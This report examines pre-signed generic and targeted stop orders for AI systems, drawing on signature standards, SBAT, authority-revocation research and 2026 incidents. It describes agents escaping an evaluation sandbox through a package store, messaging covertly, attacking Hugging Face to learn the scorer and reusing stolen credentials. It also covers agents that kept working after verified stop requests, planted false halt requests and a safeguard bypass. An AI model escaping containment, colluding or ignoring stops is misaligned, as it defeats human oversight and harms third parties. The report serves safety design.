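# Generic versus targeted pre-signed stop orders for AI deployments

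## What a stop order signed in advance contains

A stop order is a signed command that tells machines or operators to halt, suspend or cut off an AI system. The people with authority to give such a command would ordinarily sign it during an emergency. They sign a pre-signed order weeks or months earlier, and whoever holds it can then use it without them. Because nobody knows at signing which system will go wrong, the signers can write a generic order, which stops everything its receivers run, whatever its name or version, or a targeted order, which stops only the systems it names. A thief could do great damage with a generic order and little with a targeted one, but a targeted order may be useless in an emergency because it doesn't cover the system that went wrong.

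A receiver here is the machine or operator that checks an order's signature and carries it out. A deployment is one model made available for one use, customer or site, and an instance is one running copy of a model or agent. There seems to be no published study of pre-signed stop orders for AI, so the evidence comes from past AI stops, research on revoking the authority of AI agents, and older systems whose operators sign things long before they need them, such as the internet's domain name system and the Ethereum blockchain.

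### What a signature proves

Without a signature, a receiver cannot tell a genuine stop order from a fake one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, recounts a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness by planting a false emergency halt in data that AI agents read during a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on 26 of 32 planted requests. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped on none, but it also failed to stop on 47.5% of the genuine requests when it could not check their source. That figure fell to 11.7% when a signature check was available.

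Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, each signer has two mathematically linked keys: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer may publish. To sign an order, the signer's software usually condenses the text into a short string of fixed length, the digest, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature, which is sent with the text. The receiver computes the digest of the text that arrived and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. The test fails if anyone has changed a word of the order or if someone forged the signature without the private key.

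The receiver must know beforehand that the public key belongs to the signers. Otherwise, as NIST points out, anyone could make a key pair and claim to be the President of the United States. NIST also suggests that signers check their signature right after making it if the receiver will check it much later, as with every pre-signed order.

A designer would do better to put the receiver in the software that runs the model than in the model itself. Biyani and colleagues let the AI agents decide whether to stop, and some kept working after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In replayed sessions of real software developers, agents failed to stop only 1.4% of the time, but 60.8% of those failures came after a successful check. Perez observes that a model acts only through the program that runs it, and that because this program is conventional software, an operator can revoke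 its credentials or cut its connection whatever the model produces.

A successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact text, but it gives no evidence that now is the right time to act on it. NIST covers timeliness in separate guidance. *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (Barker, 2009) explains that even a date inside a signed message does not prove when the signer signed it, since the signer could have written any date. It describes two remedies. An outside authority that both sides trust can sign a statement of the time, or the receiver can send the signer fresh data, such as a random number, to include in the signed message. NIST (2025) has since proposed withdrawing the document because other standards bodies now cover timestamps more fully, but the reasoning still holds.

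Neither remedy works for a pre-signed order. A trusted timestamp can show that the signers signed in January, which nobody disputes. Including fresh data from the receiver in May would require a new signature in May, but the order was signed in advance so that the signers wouldn't be needed then. Systems for live messages reject old ones. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a scheme for authenticating the messages people send to AI agents, has a default age limit of 300 seconds. An order signed in January and used in May would exceed that limit by about four months, so the text of the order has to set the limits that freshness checks set in other systems.

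### The fields of an order

OpenC2, a command language for cyber-defence equipment that the standards body OASIS published in 2019, is a useful model for the text of a stop order. Its only required fields are an action and a target. That is enough for a command that someone sends and a machine executes within seconds, but a pre-signed order needs more required fields.

The target is what the order stops. OpenC2 lets a sender name a device, a running process or a file, among other things. It has no target type for AI models, though its rules allow new types.

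The action is what happens to the target. For an AI system, the natural choices are to slow it (by capping the requests it may handle, for instance), suspend it so that it can later resume, or shut it down. OpenC2 has a "stop" action and a "contain" action, which isolates a process so that it cannot reach anything else. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), a proposal for a standard notice to AI agents, separates "deny", meaning do not start, from "halt", meaning stop what you are doing now. Drafters can easily miss this distinction, and an order that halts every running copy of a model but does not forbid new ones may achieve very little if the operator's software restarts copies automatically.

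The period of validity is the span of dates within which receivers will accept the order, which is separate from how long the stop lasts. OpenC2's time fields concern the length of the stop, and if the sender leaves them empty, the action begins at once and never ends. An order with no expiry date of its own would stay usable for as long as receivers trusted the key, even against systems its signers had never heard of.

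The serial number prevents reuse. A released order crosses a network, and anyone who recorded it has a valid copy. Without a serial number, that copy would stop everything again if someone sent it after the operators had fixed the fault and restarted. Receivers therefore need to keep a list of the numbers they have already acted on. In *aiAuthZ*, each message carries a one-time random number for the same reason, but the system can soon delete it because any later copy will fail the 300-second limit. A receiver of six-month orders has to keep the numbers for six months, including through the shutdown that the order itself caused.

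The last field names who may release the order. An OpenC2 message has a place for the authenticated identity of whoever has authority for it. Naming someone limits who can release the order only if the receiver can check that the person releasing it is the person named.

Biyani and colleagues needed fewer fields. They signed the text of the request, a task identifier and the time of issue. But they made a new key pair for each request, discarded the private key after one use and sent the request immediately.

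An invented company will serve as the example from here on. It runs three models, A, B and C, in four deployments each, which makes 12 deployments, and its signers meet every six months to sign a fresh set of orders. Here is a generic order from that set:

> Target: every AI model you run, whatever its name or version. Action: shut down. Accept this order only once, between 1 January and 30 June 2027. Serial number: 16. The duty officer may release it.

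And here is a targeted one:

> Shut down the second deployment of model B. Accept this order only once, from 1 January to 30 June 2027. Its serial number is 6. The duty officer may release this order.

The two orders differ only in their target and their serial number, which is unique to each order. The same key signs both and both pass the same test, so the cryptography makes the order that stops a whole company no harder to use than the one that stops a twelfth of it.

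### Why anyone signs in advance

The best-documented case of signing ahead comes from the domain name system, which turns internet names into addresses. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, keeps its master key locked away and takes it out four times a year for a ceremony described in ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. The people needed to unlock the key live in different parts of the world, by design, and meet only for the ceremony. Each ceremony takes six months to plan and normally produces three months of signatures. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the company Verisign divides the coming quarter into nine ten-day slots and prepares the material for them.

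These precautions make a key hard to reach as well as hard to steal. The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out a lock at the secure facility, which delayed a ceremony for the first time in ten years. Then the pandemic kept the keyholders at home, so on 23 April 2020 ICANN signed nine months of material at once. Its cryptographic key manager, Pavez (2020), recorded handing over the last batch on 16 November, nearly seven months after the signing.

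An AI emergency could easily leave no time for any of this. Perez notes that a stop command that arrives seconds late may arrive after the harm is done. If the signers need even an hour to gather and unlock a key, any stop needed sooner requires either an order they signed in advance or a key that is easier to reach, and therefore easier to steal.

The comparison with ICANN fails on the point that matters most for choosing between generic and targeted orders. ICANN knew in April exactly which keys it was signing for November, whereas the signers of a stop order do not know what they are signing for. OASIS states that OpenC2 assumes someone has detected the event and decided to act, that the act is warranted, and that sender and recipient are authenticated and authorised. Signers working six months ahead can vouch for their own identity and authority, but they leave it to whoever releases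 the order to judge on the day whether the act is warranted.

People can prepare without giving up that judgement by using a pre-written order, which they draft and check in advance but which has no force until someone authorises it in the emergency. The documentation of Lido, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, shows both pre-written and pre-signed orders. Lido relies on validators, computers that help to confirm transactions, and a validator leaves the network when its operator submits an exit message. The message contains a date in Ethereum's own units, the validator's number and a signature. Lido's software can produce the message without the signature, ready for checking, as a pre-written order. Adding the signature makes it a pre-signed one. Lido discourages operators from storing signed messages as they are, because an attacker who obtained them could submit them and make every validator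 they covered leave. To use an unsigned message, the attacker would still need the validator's private key.

A thief can use a stolen stop order without anyone else's help only if it was signed in advance. The drawback of an order that is written in advance but left unsigned is that someone with signing authority must be awake, reachable and in possession of a key when it is needed.

### Misfit and false stop

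A set of pre-signed orders can fail in two ways. A misfit occurs when no order in the set names what has to be stopped. A false stop is one caused by a stolen, mistaken or premature order.

The likelihood of a misfit and the damage from a false stop both depend on the target field, which names the systems to stop. A misfit occurs when an emergency requires stopping a system that no order in the safe names. Naming more systems in an order makes a misfit less likely but a false stop more damaging. The signers cannot avoid this tradeoff by naming exactly the systems that will need to stop, because they must fix the list before they know which systems those are.

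A company that holds a generic order never has a misfit for anything its receivers run. But if one deployment out of 12 is faulty and only the generic order covers it, using that order also shuts down the 11 healthy deployments. This is not a false stop, because the emergency is real, but the loss of the healthy deployments may be large enough to make the duty officer hesitate.

Even very simple machines have a version of this problem. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators, for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. The parallel is imperfect, since an escalator's button always stops the escalator it sits on, while a misfit is more like pressing the button and finding that it belongs to a different escalator.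 OpenC2 covers this case with code 404, which a receiver returns when it finds nothing that matches the command.

### How many orders the example company needs

To avoid misfits by signing one order for every combination of its 12 deployments, the company would need 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 orders, leaving out the empty combination. A thirteenth deployment would raise the number to 8,191.

The 4,095 combinations don't each need their own order, because the duty officer can release several orders together. Stopping the second deployment of B and the fourth of C, for example, takes two single orders, and 12 single orders are enough to cover every combination. The company also signs three group orders, which are broader than single orders but narrower than a generic one. Each stops a defined family of deployments, in this case all deployments of one model. One generic order brings the total to 16.

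Although single orders already reach every combination, the four broader ones save time, since releasing one replaces releasing four or 12 single orders. More importantly, they can stop systems that did not exist on the day of signing. Suppose that in March the company opens a fifth deployment of model B, and in April it launches a new model, D, in a single deployment.

| Order | Number held | Deployments one order stops in January | Reaches the fifth deployment of B? | Reaches model D? |
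|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 12 | 1 | No | No |
| Group | 3 | 4 | Yes, the order for B | No |
| Generic | 1 | 12 | Yes | Yes |

The group order for B covers the new deployment only if its target is written as "all deployments of model B" rather than as a list of the four that existed in January. The set has no group order for model D, so if D goes wrong in May, the only order that covers it will also shut down the company's other 13 deployments.

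## Working out what an order would have to name: evidence from real AI stops

The count of 16 orders is based on the assumption that the example company's models and deployments are the right things to name. To check this, the designer has to list everything the company can stop separately, then ask whether that list would have worked in real emergencies. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are documented well enough for this check, and a list of models and customer deployments would have worked poorly in both.

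### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The government has not published the order, so this account of its content comes from Anthropic, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce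 Department had sent it.

The directive named two models and one class of user. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The company could switch off a model, so it withdrew both from everyone and kept its other models running.

However precisely the signers of a stop order word its target, the receiver needs a record or switch that separates what the order covers from what it doesn't. Without one, the receiver must either stop too much or fail to carry out the order. A designer can test each proposed target by asking which record the receiver would look up. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig drew a similar lesson, advising AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal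 controls to establish their users' nationality.

Access came back in stages, which suggests that Anthropic could separate one model from another, one customer organisation from another, and its own services from other companies' clouds. Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services the next day, with access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow.

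The last and narrowest stop was a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic trained it after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code exploiting one. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. If the classifier had existed on 12 June, the company could have offered to block one kind of request instead of withdrawing two models. However, it flags harmless coding requests more often than the earlier safeguards did.

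An order that names a model is a poor way to stop a capability that many models share. Anthropic thought the directive unjustified partly because, in its tests, several less capable models, including two from other companies, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the order removed two models but left the ability that worried the government widely available. The tests come from the company the order targeted, but the government has disclosed no specific finding that contradicts them.

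### Agents that belonged to no deployment

The July incident began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which AI agents try to turn software flaws into working attacks. The test used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no direct access to the internet. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. They learned to leave one another messages there, and then to reach the internet through it. OpenAI blames this partly on impossible tasks. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

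*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates how many agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in experiments that began on 8 July. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack, mainly to find out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes they sometimes noticed late.

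Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible or which model they used. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says it closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It could do this without identifying the model because each measure applied to something it controlled. An order naming an OpenAI model would not have helped Hugging Face, because it could not have picked the right model and was not running the agents.

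The stop was only partial. Some of the fall in activity occurred because many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Agents were still breaking into systems on OpenAI's own network on 19 July, when an alert led staff to start shutting down the evaluation. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on Hugging Face's infrastructure before the two companies' teams connected.

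Suppose OpenAI had signed a set of stop orders on 11 June, a month before the agents first broke into Hugging Face. The company began training the research model that same day, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The table compares targets the signers might have chosen.

| Target written on 11 June | Share of the attacking agents reached | What else the order would stop |
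|---|---|---|
| Every customer deployment | None | All of OpenAI's products |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 5% | Customers' use of that model |
| The research model | About 95%, if the signers already had a name for it | Other research on that model |
| All ExploitGym runs | All or nearly all | Nothing outside that evaluation |
| Everything in the research environment | All | Other evaluations and training there |

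A company that thinks in terms of its products would most naturally target every customer deployment, but that order would have caused the most damage and reached none of the attackers. The two targets that fit best are an activity, ExploitGym runs, and a place, the whole research environment. An order for ExploitGym runs is narrower, but its signers would have had to foresee that this particular evaluation might need an emergency stop. They could have signed an order for the whole research environment without foreseeing that.

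OpenAI's own stops followed a similar pattern. Its staff first stopped ExploitGym runs on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. By 23 July they had reported that all work on the research model's family was shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped training and running the research model and others derived from it. On 29 July OpenAI shut down another checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family, which it had identified only after the earlier shutdown. An order to stop a whole family of models can therefore miss any member that is not on the list its receivers use to recognise them.

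An order that only shut down the agents would still have left some of their work in place. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents had installed a script that checked for new commands every five seconds. Inside OpenAI, earlier agents had left behind stolen key material, which agents running a different model found on 19 July and used to regain administrator access.

Even the right order would also have worked only if someone had been willing to use it. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up suspicious network activity, and investigators traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that they lacked a way to stop it. A better list of targets would not have changed their decision. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause activity they cannot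 clear within 30 minutes.

### What stopped other harmful systems

Two incidents are a small basis for designing an order, so it helps that Perez examined far more, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop the classification rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements under a written procedure, personally decided the hard cases, and removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

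In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. A withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. For example, a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. Perez counts that as no stop, even though the mall docked its robots within days.

Of the 241 systems that stopped, a technical cut-off inside the system stopped only 32. Companies withdrew 76 themselves, government agencies halted 58, courts halted 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Perez did not record how much each stop covered, but the examples resemble group orders more than either extreme. Uber suspended all its self-driving tests after one car killed a pedestrian, and the US aviation regulator grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes.

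Among the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have used an existing means in 340 and did not, much as at OpenAI on 27 June. In the other 632 a stop was possible but some element of it was missing. Perez asked whether that element was the authority to order the stop or the technology to perform it, and the answer varied with how independently the system acted:

| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
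|---|---|---|
| Tools that do not act on their own | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agents acting over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 |

A pre-signed order can supply authority if its signers have power over the system it names. Legislation could extend that power to more people, and a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress in July 2026. But most of the agents in the table lacked the technology to carry out a stop order, even a validly signed one. The evidence on software agents is limited, because 23 of the 30 agents without that technology were vehicles or robots and only six were software.

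Some of these figures are more reliable than others. In about 80% of incidents, the two language models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance agreement, the scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Perez notes that this correction is harsh when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. The models could also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five.

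The finding that nothing stopped most of these systems is robust, because deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the share from 80% to about 86%. But it covers only reported incidents, and the database is less likely to include stops that quietly prevented harm. The split between missing authority and missing technology is less reliable, because Perez has no figure for how often the models agreed on it, and the rules assigned deepfakes and similar content to missing authority by convention.

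### How finely an operator can stop an agent

An agent can be stopped at several levels, from one request to a customer's whole account, and the July incident gives some idea of how well each would work.

The smallest unit is a single request, which is what Anthropic's classifiers block. Other controls block a single action. In one mode of OpenAI's coding product Codex, a second model reviews any action that needs special permission and then either blocks it or asks the user. The ExploitGym agents ran without this check. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later applied it to records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Controls of this kind run automatically, all day, and nobody could sign a separate order for each request. The signers could instead prepare an order that switches such a control on, or to its strictest setting.

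The next level is the session, one continuous run of an agent on a task. Ending a session stops one instance, which is enough if that instance is working alone. In July, ending one session would often have achieved little. One agent set up the message board and, about ten hours later, handed its research to a second agent with the same task, which then directed hundreds of others. Stopping the first agent after that would have left the project running.

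An operator may instead want to stop every agent of one kind across all sessions. OpenAI was still developing company-wide tools to halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or task when it published its account of the incident in August. These categories are useful for pre-signed orders because a type can exist months before the agents that belong to it.

At the broadest level, a provider can disable an account or revoke its credentials, which cuts off everything that depends on them. But agents and accounts may not match. The attackers found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that belonged to other people, so disabling those accounts would have locked out their owners. Inside OpenAI, many research jobs shared a single Artifactory credential, and revoking it would also have cut off jobs that were working as intended. This resembles Anthropic's problem with nationality but is easier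 to fix, because a company can give each agent its own credential before any emergency.

### An inventory for the example company

Suppose that in January the example company lists its AI systems by where models are running instead of by what it sells. It finds its 12 deployments, two of which run on an outside cloud. It also finds a coding assistant, built on model C, that only its own staff use. Researchers are evaluating all three models in a separate test environment, along with an early version of model D, which the company will launch in April. Training of D continues on another group of machines.

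| System | Who would carry out a stop | Do the 16 orders reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten deployments on the company's own servers | The software that runs the models | Yes |
| Two deployments on an outside cloud | The cloud provider | Only if the provider has agreed to accept the orders |
| The staff coding assistant | The company's internal IT system | Only the generic order clearly does; the group order for C covers "deployments" |
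| The test environment | The software that starts and stops tests | Only the generic order, and only if this software is a receiver |
| The training of model D | The software that manages training | Perhaps the generic order, if training counts as running a model |

Three of these five rows have no targeted order, although the company thought its set was complete. If the company installed receivers only where it serves customers, even the generic order would miss the tests and the training. The designer can close the gaps by adding a receiver for each of the three internal systems and signing one order for each, which brings the set from 16 orders to 19. For the coding assistant and the test environment, the orders should shut down the agents and revoke their credentials, since the agents in July left working keys behind.

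In the first emergency, agents under test attack another company, and the duty officer releases the order for the test environment. That stops work on four models without interrupting service to customers, so a thief who stole this order could delay the company's research but could not take down its products. In the second, the government bars foreign nationals from model B, and nothing in the inventory separates users by nationality. The duty officer has to release the group order for B and shut down all four of its deployments, unless one of them serves a single organisation that has already checked its users. In that case, the officer could keep that deployment running by releasing single orders for the other three.

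Another advantage of the test-environment order is that it already covers model D in January, when D has no deployment and perhaps no settled name, because the order targets the place where D runs.

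## Naming models and instances that do not exist yet

Besides naming a place, signers can cover systems that nobody has built yet by referring to a system's family, its version, whoever authorised it, its entry in a list or its behaviour. With all of these, the receiver has to find out something that isn't in the order's text on the day the order is used, and whoever supplies that information gains some control over what the order stops. Exact names largely avoid this dependence, but they go out of date.

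### Exact names

The most exact name for a model is a file hash, a short code computed from the contents of the model file. The receiver computes the hash of each model file it is running and stops those that match. It will not stop a different model by mistake, but it will stop every deployment that runs the same file, including healthy ones. Any change to the file, even a short round of extra training, produces a new hash that the order doesn't cover. An identifier that the operator assigns, such as "second deployment of model B", still applies after retraining as long as the operator keeps it.

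Neither kind of name covers anything created after signing. Suppose a company replaces a share r of its deployments each month, picking them at random and keeping the total constant. Exact names signed t months ago still cover (1 − r)^t of the running deployments. If r is 15%, they cover 85% after one month, 61% after three and 38% after six. By the end of June, the single orders would reach only four or five of the example company's 12 deployments. If an emergency is equally likely on any day and in any deployment, average coverage over the six months is 64%, so more than a third of emergencies would occur in deployments the single orders don't cover. Signing new orders every three months would raise the average to 79%.

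The 15% figure is an illustration, and real replacement is not random. If a company keeps replacing the same two experimental deployments and leaves the other ten alone, the names in its orders will stay current for longer than the formula predicts. But if new systems are more likely to go wrong than old ones, the missing names will be those of the systems the company is most likely to need to stop. OpenAI's research model began training only a month before agents running on it attacked Hugging Face.

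Instance names go out of date even faster, since many of the runs in OpenAI's evaluation lasted a few days at most. An order signed months ahead therefore has to describe instances by something they have in common.

### Families and generations

A group order such as "all deployments of model B" relies on a shared label. The receiver looks for the label on each system it runs, or checks a list of the family's members. The order misses any member without the label, such as the checkpoint that OpenAI found late, and any copy that someone has retrained and renamed. The example company could accidentally exempt its own model from the order by calling the next version model E. The order also stops every healthy member of the family, including any that the company has already repaired.

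Generation numbers can separate repaired systems from unrepaired ones, and makers of personal computers adopted them after exact names had failed. Secure Boot, a feature of most PCs, allows only signed software to run during startup. If a signed program had a serious flaw, the usual remedy was to add its hash to a blocklist stored in the PC. Debian's *SBAT.md*, a copy of the official documentation for the newer scheme, explains why this became impractical. In 2020, a flaw called BootHole was disclosed in GRUB, a program that starts Linux. Many organisations had signed their own copies of GRUB, often in several versions, so blocking the flaw took 150 hashes and three certificates. These filled 10 of the 32 kilobytes that PCs typically reserve for the list. Blocking the main signing authorities' certificates instead would have disabled too much unaffected software, since one such certificate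 generally covers a year of signed programs.

Under the newer scheme, Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), each program carries a name and a generation number inside its signed file. Developers raise the number when they fix a serious flaw. The blocklist needs only a line such as "grub,4", and the PC refuses to start any copy of GRUB with a lower number. After the next serious flaw, the maintainers change the 4 to a 5, which takes no more space.

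A separate number for each product makes it possible to handle a single distributor's mistakes. The Linux distributor Debian once shipped a GRUB labelled generation 3 without the fixes that generation 3 was supposed to include. Debian's *SbatLevel_Variable.txt*, which reproduces the scheme's list of minimums, shows that the maintainers added a line in January 2023 requiring generation 4 of Debian's version. They dropped that line in April 2024, when raising the general minimum to 4 made it unnecessary.

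An AI company could number its deployments in the same way and raise the number with each safety fix. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 would have counted as such a fix. An order against every deployment below the new number would have stopped the copies without the classifier but not those with it, whereas an order naming Fable 5 would have stopped both.

Choosing the number is hard for a pre-signed order. SBAT's maintainers set a minimum after they know which version contains the fix, but signers in January don't know what will need fixing. They could sign one order for each number the company might reach. If model B is at generation 1 in January and gets at most one safety fix a month, six orders, from "below generation 2" to "below generation 7", would last until the end of June. The duty officer would release the one that matches the latest fix. The signers could also sign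 a template order, with the number left blank for someone to fill in later.

Until a fix exists, a generation order stops every copy that a group order would, because every copy has a number below the one that would mark the repair. For products that no longer receive fixes, SBAT's documentation recommends setting the minimum above the number on any copy ever signed, which disables the whole product. Signers who set the minimum too high for an AI model would accidentally disable every copy of it.

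The scheme does not cover software without a generation number. When SBAT began, the Linux kernel had no number, and the only way to block a bad kernel was to revoke the key that had signed it. An AI stop order could treat an unnumbered deployment as generation 0. It would then apply to systems whose operators had skipped the numbering, but also to harmless ones that nobody had numbered yet.

### The update that stopped Linux from starting

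In August 2024, a Windows security update raised the SBAT minimums on PCs, and some machines that ran both Windows and Linux could no longer start Linux. Microsoft (2024) says it had meant to skip machines with both systems, but its detection missed some customised set-ups. Matthew Garrett, who wrote the first prototype of shim (the small program that starts GRUB), explained on the blog mjg59 that several Linux distributors had not shipped a GRUB with the newer generation number. On the affected machines, GRUB fell below the minimum Microsoft had set, so shim blocked it, as it was designed to.

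Ubuntu's *SBAT self-check failed* (2024) gives a slightly different cause: the update blocked versions of shim itself older than 15.8. Both accounts may be right, since Microsoft's later instructions cite one flaw in GRUB and one in shim. Ubuntu's newest release was unaffected once installed, but its installation media still carried shim 15.7, so people could not install it on an updated PC without first switching Secure Boot off. The advice for older installations was to switch Secure Boot off, update shim, restart the machine to reset the minimums, and switch Secure Boot back on. Owners therefore had to disable the equivalent of a stop order's receiver to recover from the stop.

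Comparing generation numbers worked throughout. Microsoft's exception failed because it depended on recognising machines that ran both systems. The US directive in June 2026 similarly depended on recognising foreign nationals. Signers who write an exception into a target field therefore need to check that the receiver can recognise the exempt systems as well as the covered ones.

The episode also shows how much a generation order depends on everyone having installed the fix. In September 2023, the scheme's maintainers drew up a minimum of generation 4 for GRUB, but shim did not deliver it because some distributors had not yet shipped the repaired version. That minimum did not reappear in their list until April 2024. An AI company in an emergency can't wait seven months, so its order would also shut down every customer whose deployment had not yet been repaired.

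### Everything that one source authorised

An AI agent acts on authority that someone grants it, for instance by issuing a credential or assigning a task. A stop order's target field can name the person or department that grants this authority, and that person or department may exist years before the agents do. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how to withdraw everything that depends on one such source, which it calls a root. Ending the process that launched an agent is not enough, because the agent may have left behind scheduled jobs, queued messages or credentials it passed to other agents.

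In their design, each source issues authority in numbered epochs. Suppose the example company's research division is in epoch 7 and has authorised a search agent that the sales division has also authorised. The company withdraws the research division's authority as follows:

1. A central ledger retires epoch 7 and moves the division to epoch 8. Zhu and Wang call this the cut. From then on, nobody can issue, pass on or enlarge authority under epoch 7. The ledger also freezes a list of every service where that authority might be in use and every message already travelling between them.
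2. The company's software works out which tasks, credentials and messages are actually relying on epoch 7. The search agent is among them if it is currently working for the research division.
3. Each provider, meaning each service that carries out agents' actions, verifies the cut and sets up its own barrier. It rejects any later action that relies on epoch 7 and issues a receipt for each relevant action it had already accepted.
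4. The search agent may continue only if it switches to a current grant from the sales division, for the same remaining work and with no wider powers. If its work needed permission from both divisions, it has to stop.
5. The providers account for every message on the frozen list as accepted, refused or expired. Without this, two providers could each truthfully report that they had nothing left to do while a message was travelling between them.
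6. Each provider signs a report, and a separate checker combines the reports into one of three verdicts: all activity under epoch 7 has ended, some is still going on, or the evidence is insufficient. A provider's silence never counts as success.

Moving to epoch 8 does not authorise anything by itself. To restart its agents, the research division needs a new grant.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version in 17 scenarios. In one group of tests, a worker process had already scheduled an action when the controller tried to stop it. Sending a cancellation failed in both tests: the worker acknowledged the message, but the action still went ahead. Making the cut without a barrier also failed, in one test. With both a cut and a barrier, the service rejected the action in both tests, and did so again after a restart and when a second process was using out-of-date records. All 17 scenarios ended as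 the researchers had specified beforehand. They then altered records of the runs in 44 ways, recomputing the checksums to hide the changes, and a separately written checker rejected all 44.

These tests show that the program follows the design and that the barrier, rather than the cancellation or the cut, blocks the late action. They give no evidence about commercial services, because everything ran locally with simulated actions. The design also assumes that the frozen list is complete. If a provider can neither report what is outstanding nor enforce a barrier, the verdict stays at "insufficient evidence" however long the company waits.

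A pre-signed order could say "retire epoch 7 of the research division" or "retire the division's current epoch". An order for epoch 7 can't be reused after it is carried out, because it has no effect once the division is in epoch 8. But if the company retires epoch 7 in March for some other reason, the order becomes useless three months before it expires. An order for the current epoch works for the full six months but relies on its serial number to prevent reuse.

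Either version would miss agents that use someone else's authority, as OpenAI's agents did with the credentials they found at Hugging Face. The order would also stop every healthy agent that depended only on the research division.

The rule that lets the search agent keep running is right when the problem lies with the source, such as a division whose account an intruder has taken over. But when the problem lies with the agent itself, for example because it is attacking other companies, a second grant is no reason to keep it running, and the duty officer needs an order that names its model or the place where it runs.

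### Withdrawing one delegation

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose something narrower, which is to withdraw a single delegation from one agent to another. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent have each authorised an email agent, which has authorised a translation agent. If the scheduling agent's delegation goes, the email and translation agents can both carry on, because the billing agent's delegation still supports them. In general, when someone withdraws delegation e from a network of delegations G, the agents that lose their authority are

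reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

where reach(G) is the set of agents connected to some original source of authority by a chain of delegations, and the backslash means "leaving out". The formula takes every agent that had authority before the withdrawal and leaves out those that still have it afterwards.

Liu and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones on 500 runs of agent workflows. The first stops the agent that loses a delegation and everything below it. In 320 cases where the agent had a second source of authority, the first rule always stopped it, while Liu and colleagues' rule always let it continue. The second follows delegations only within one organisation, and it stopped too few agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should also have stopped an agent in another organisation. These totals overstate the evidence, because the runs were 25 set-ups repeated 20 times each,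 so the 320 cases probably amount to 16 distinct ones. The results also follow almost directly from how the researchers defined the rules.

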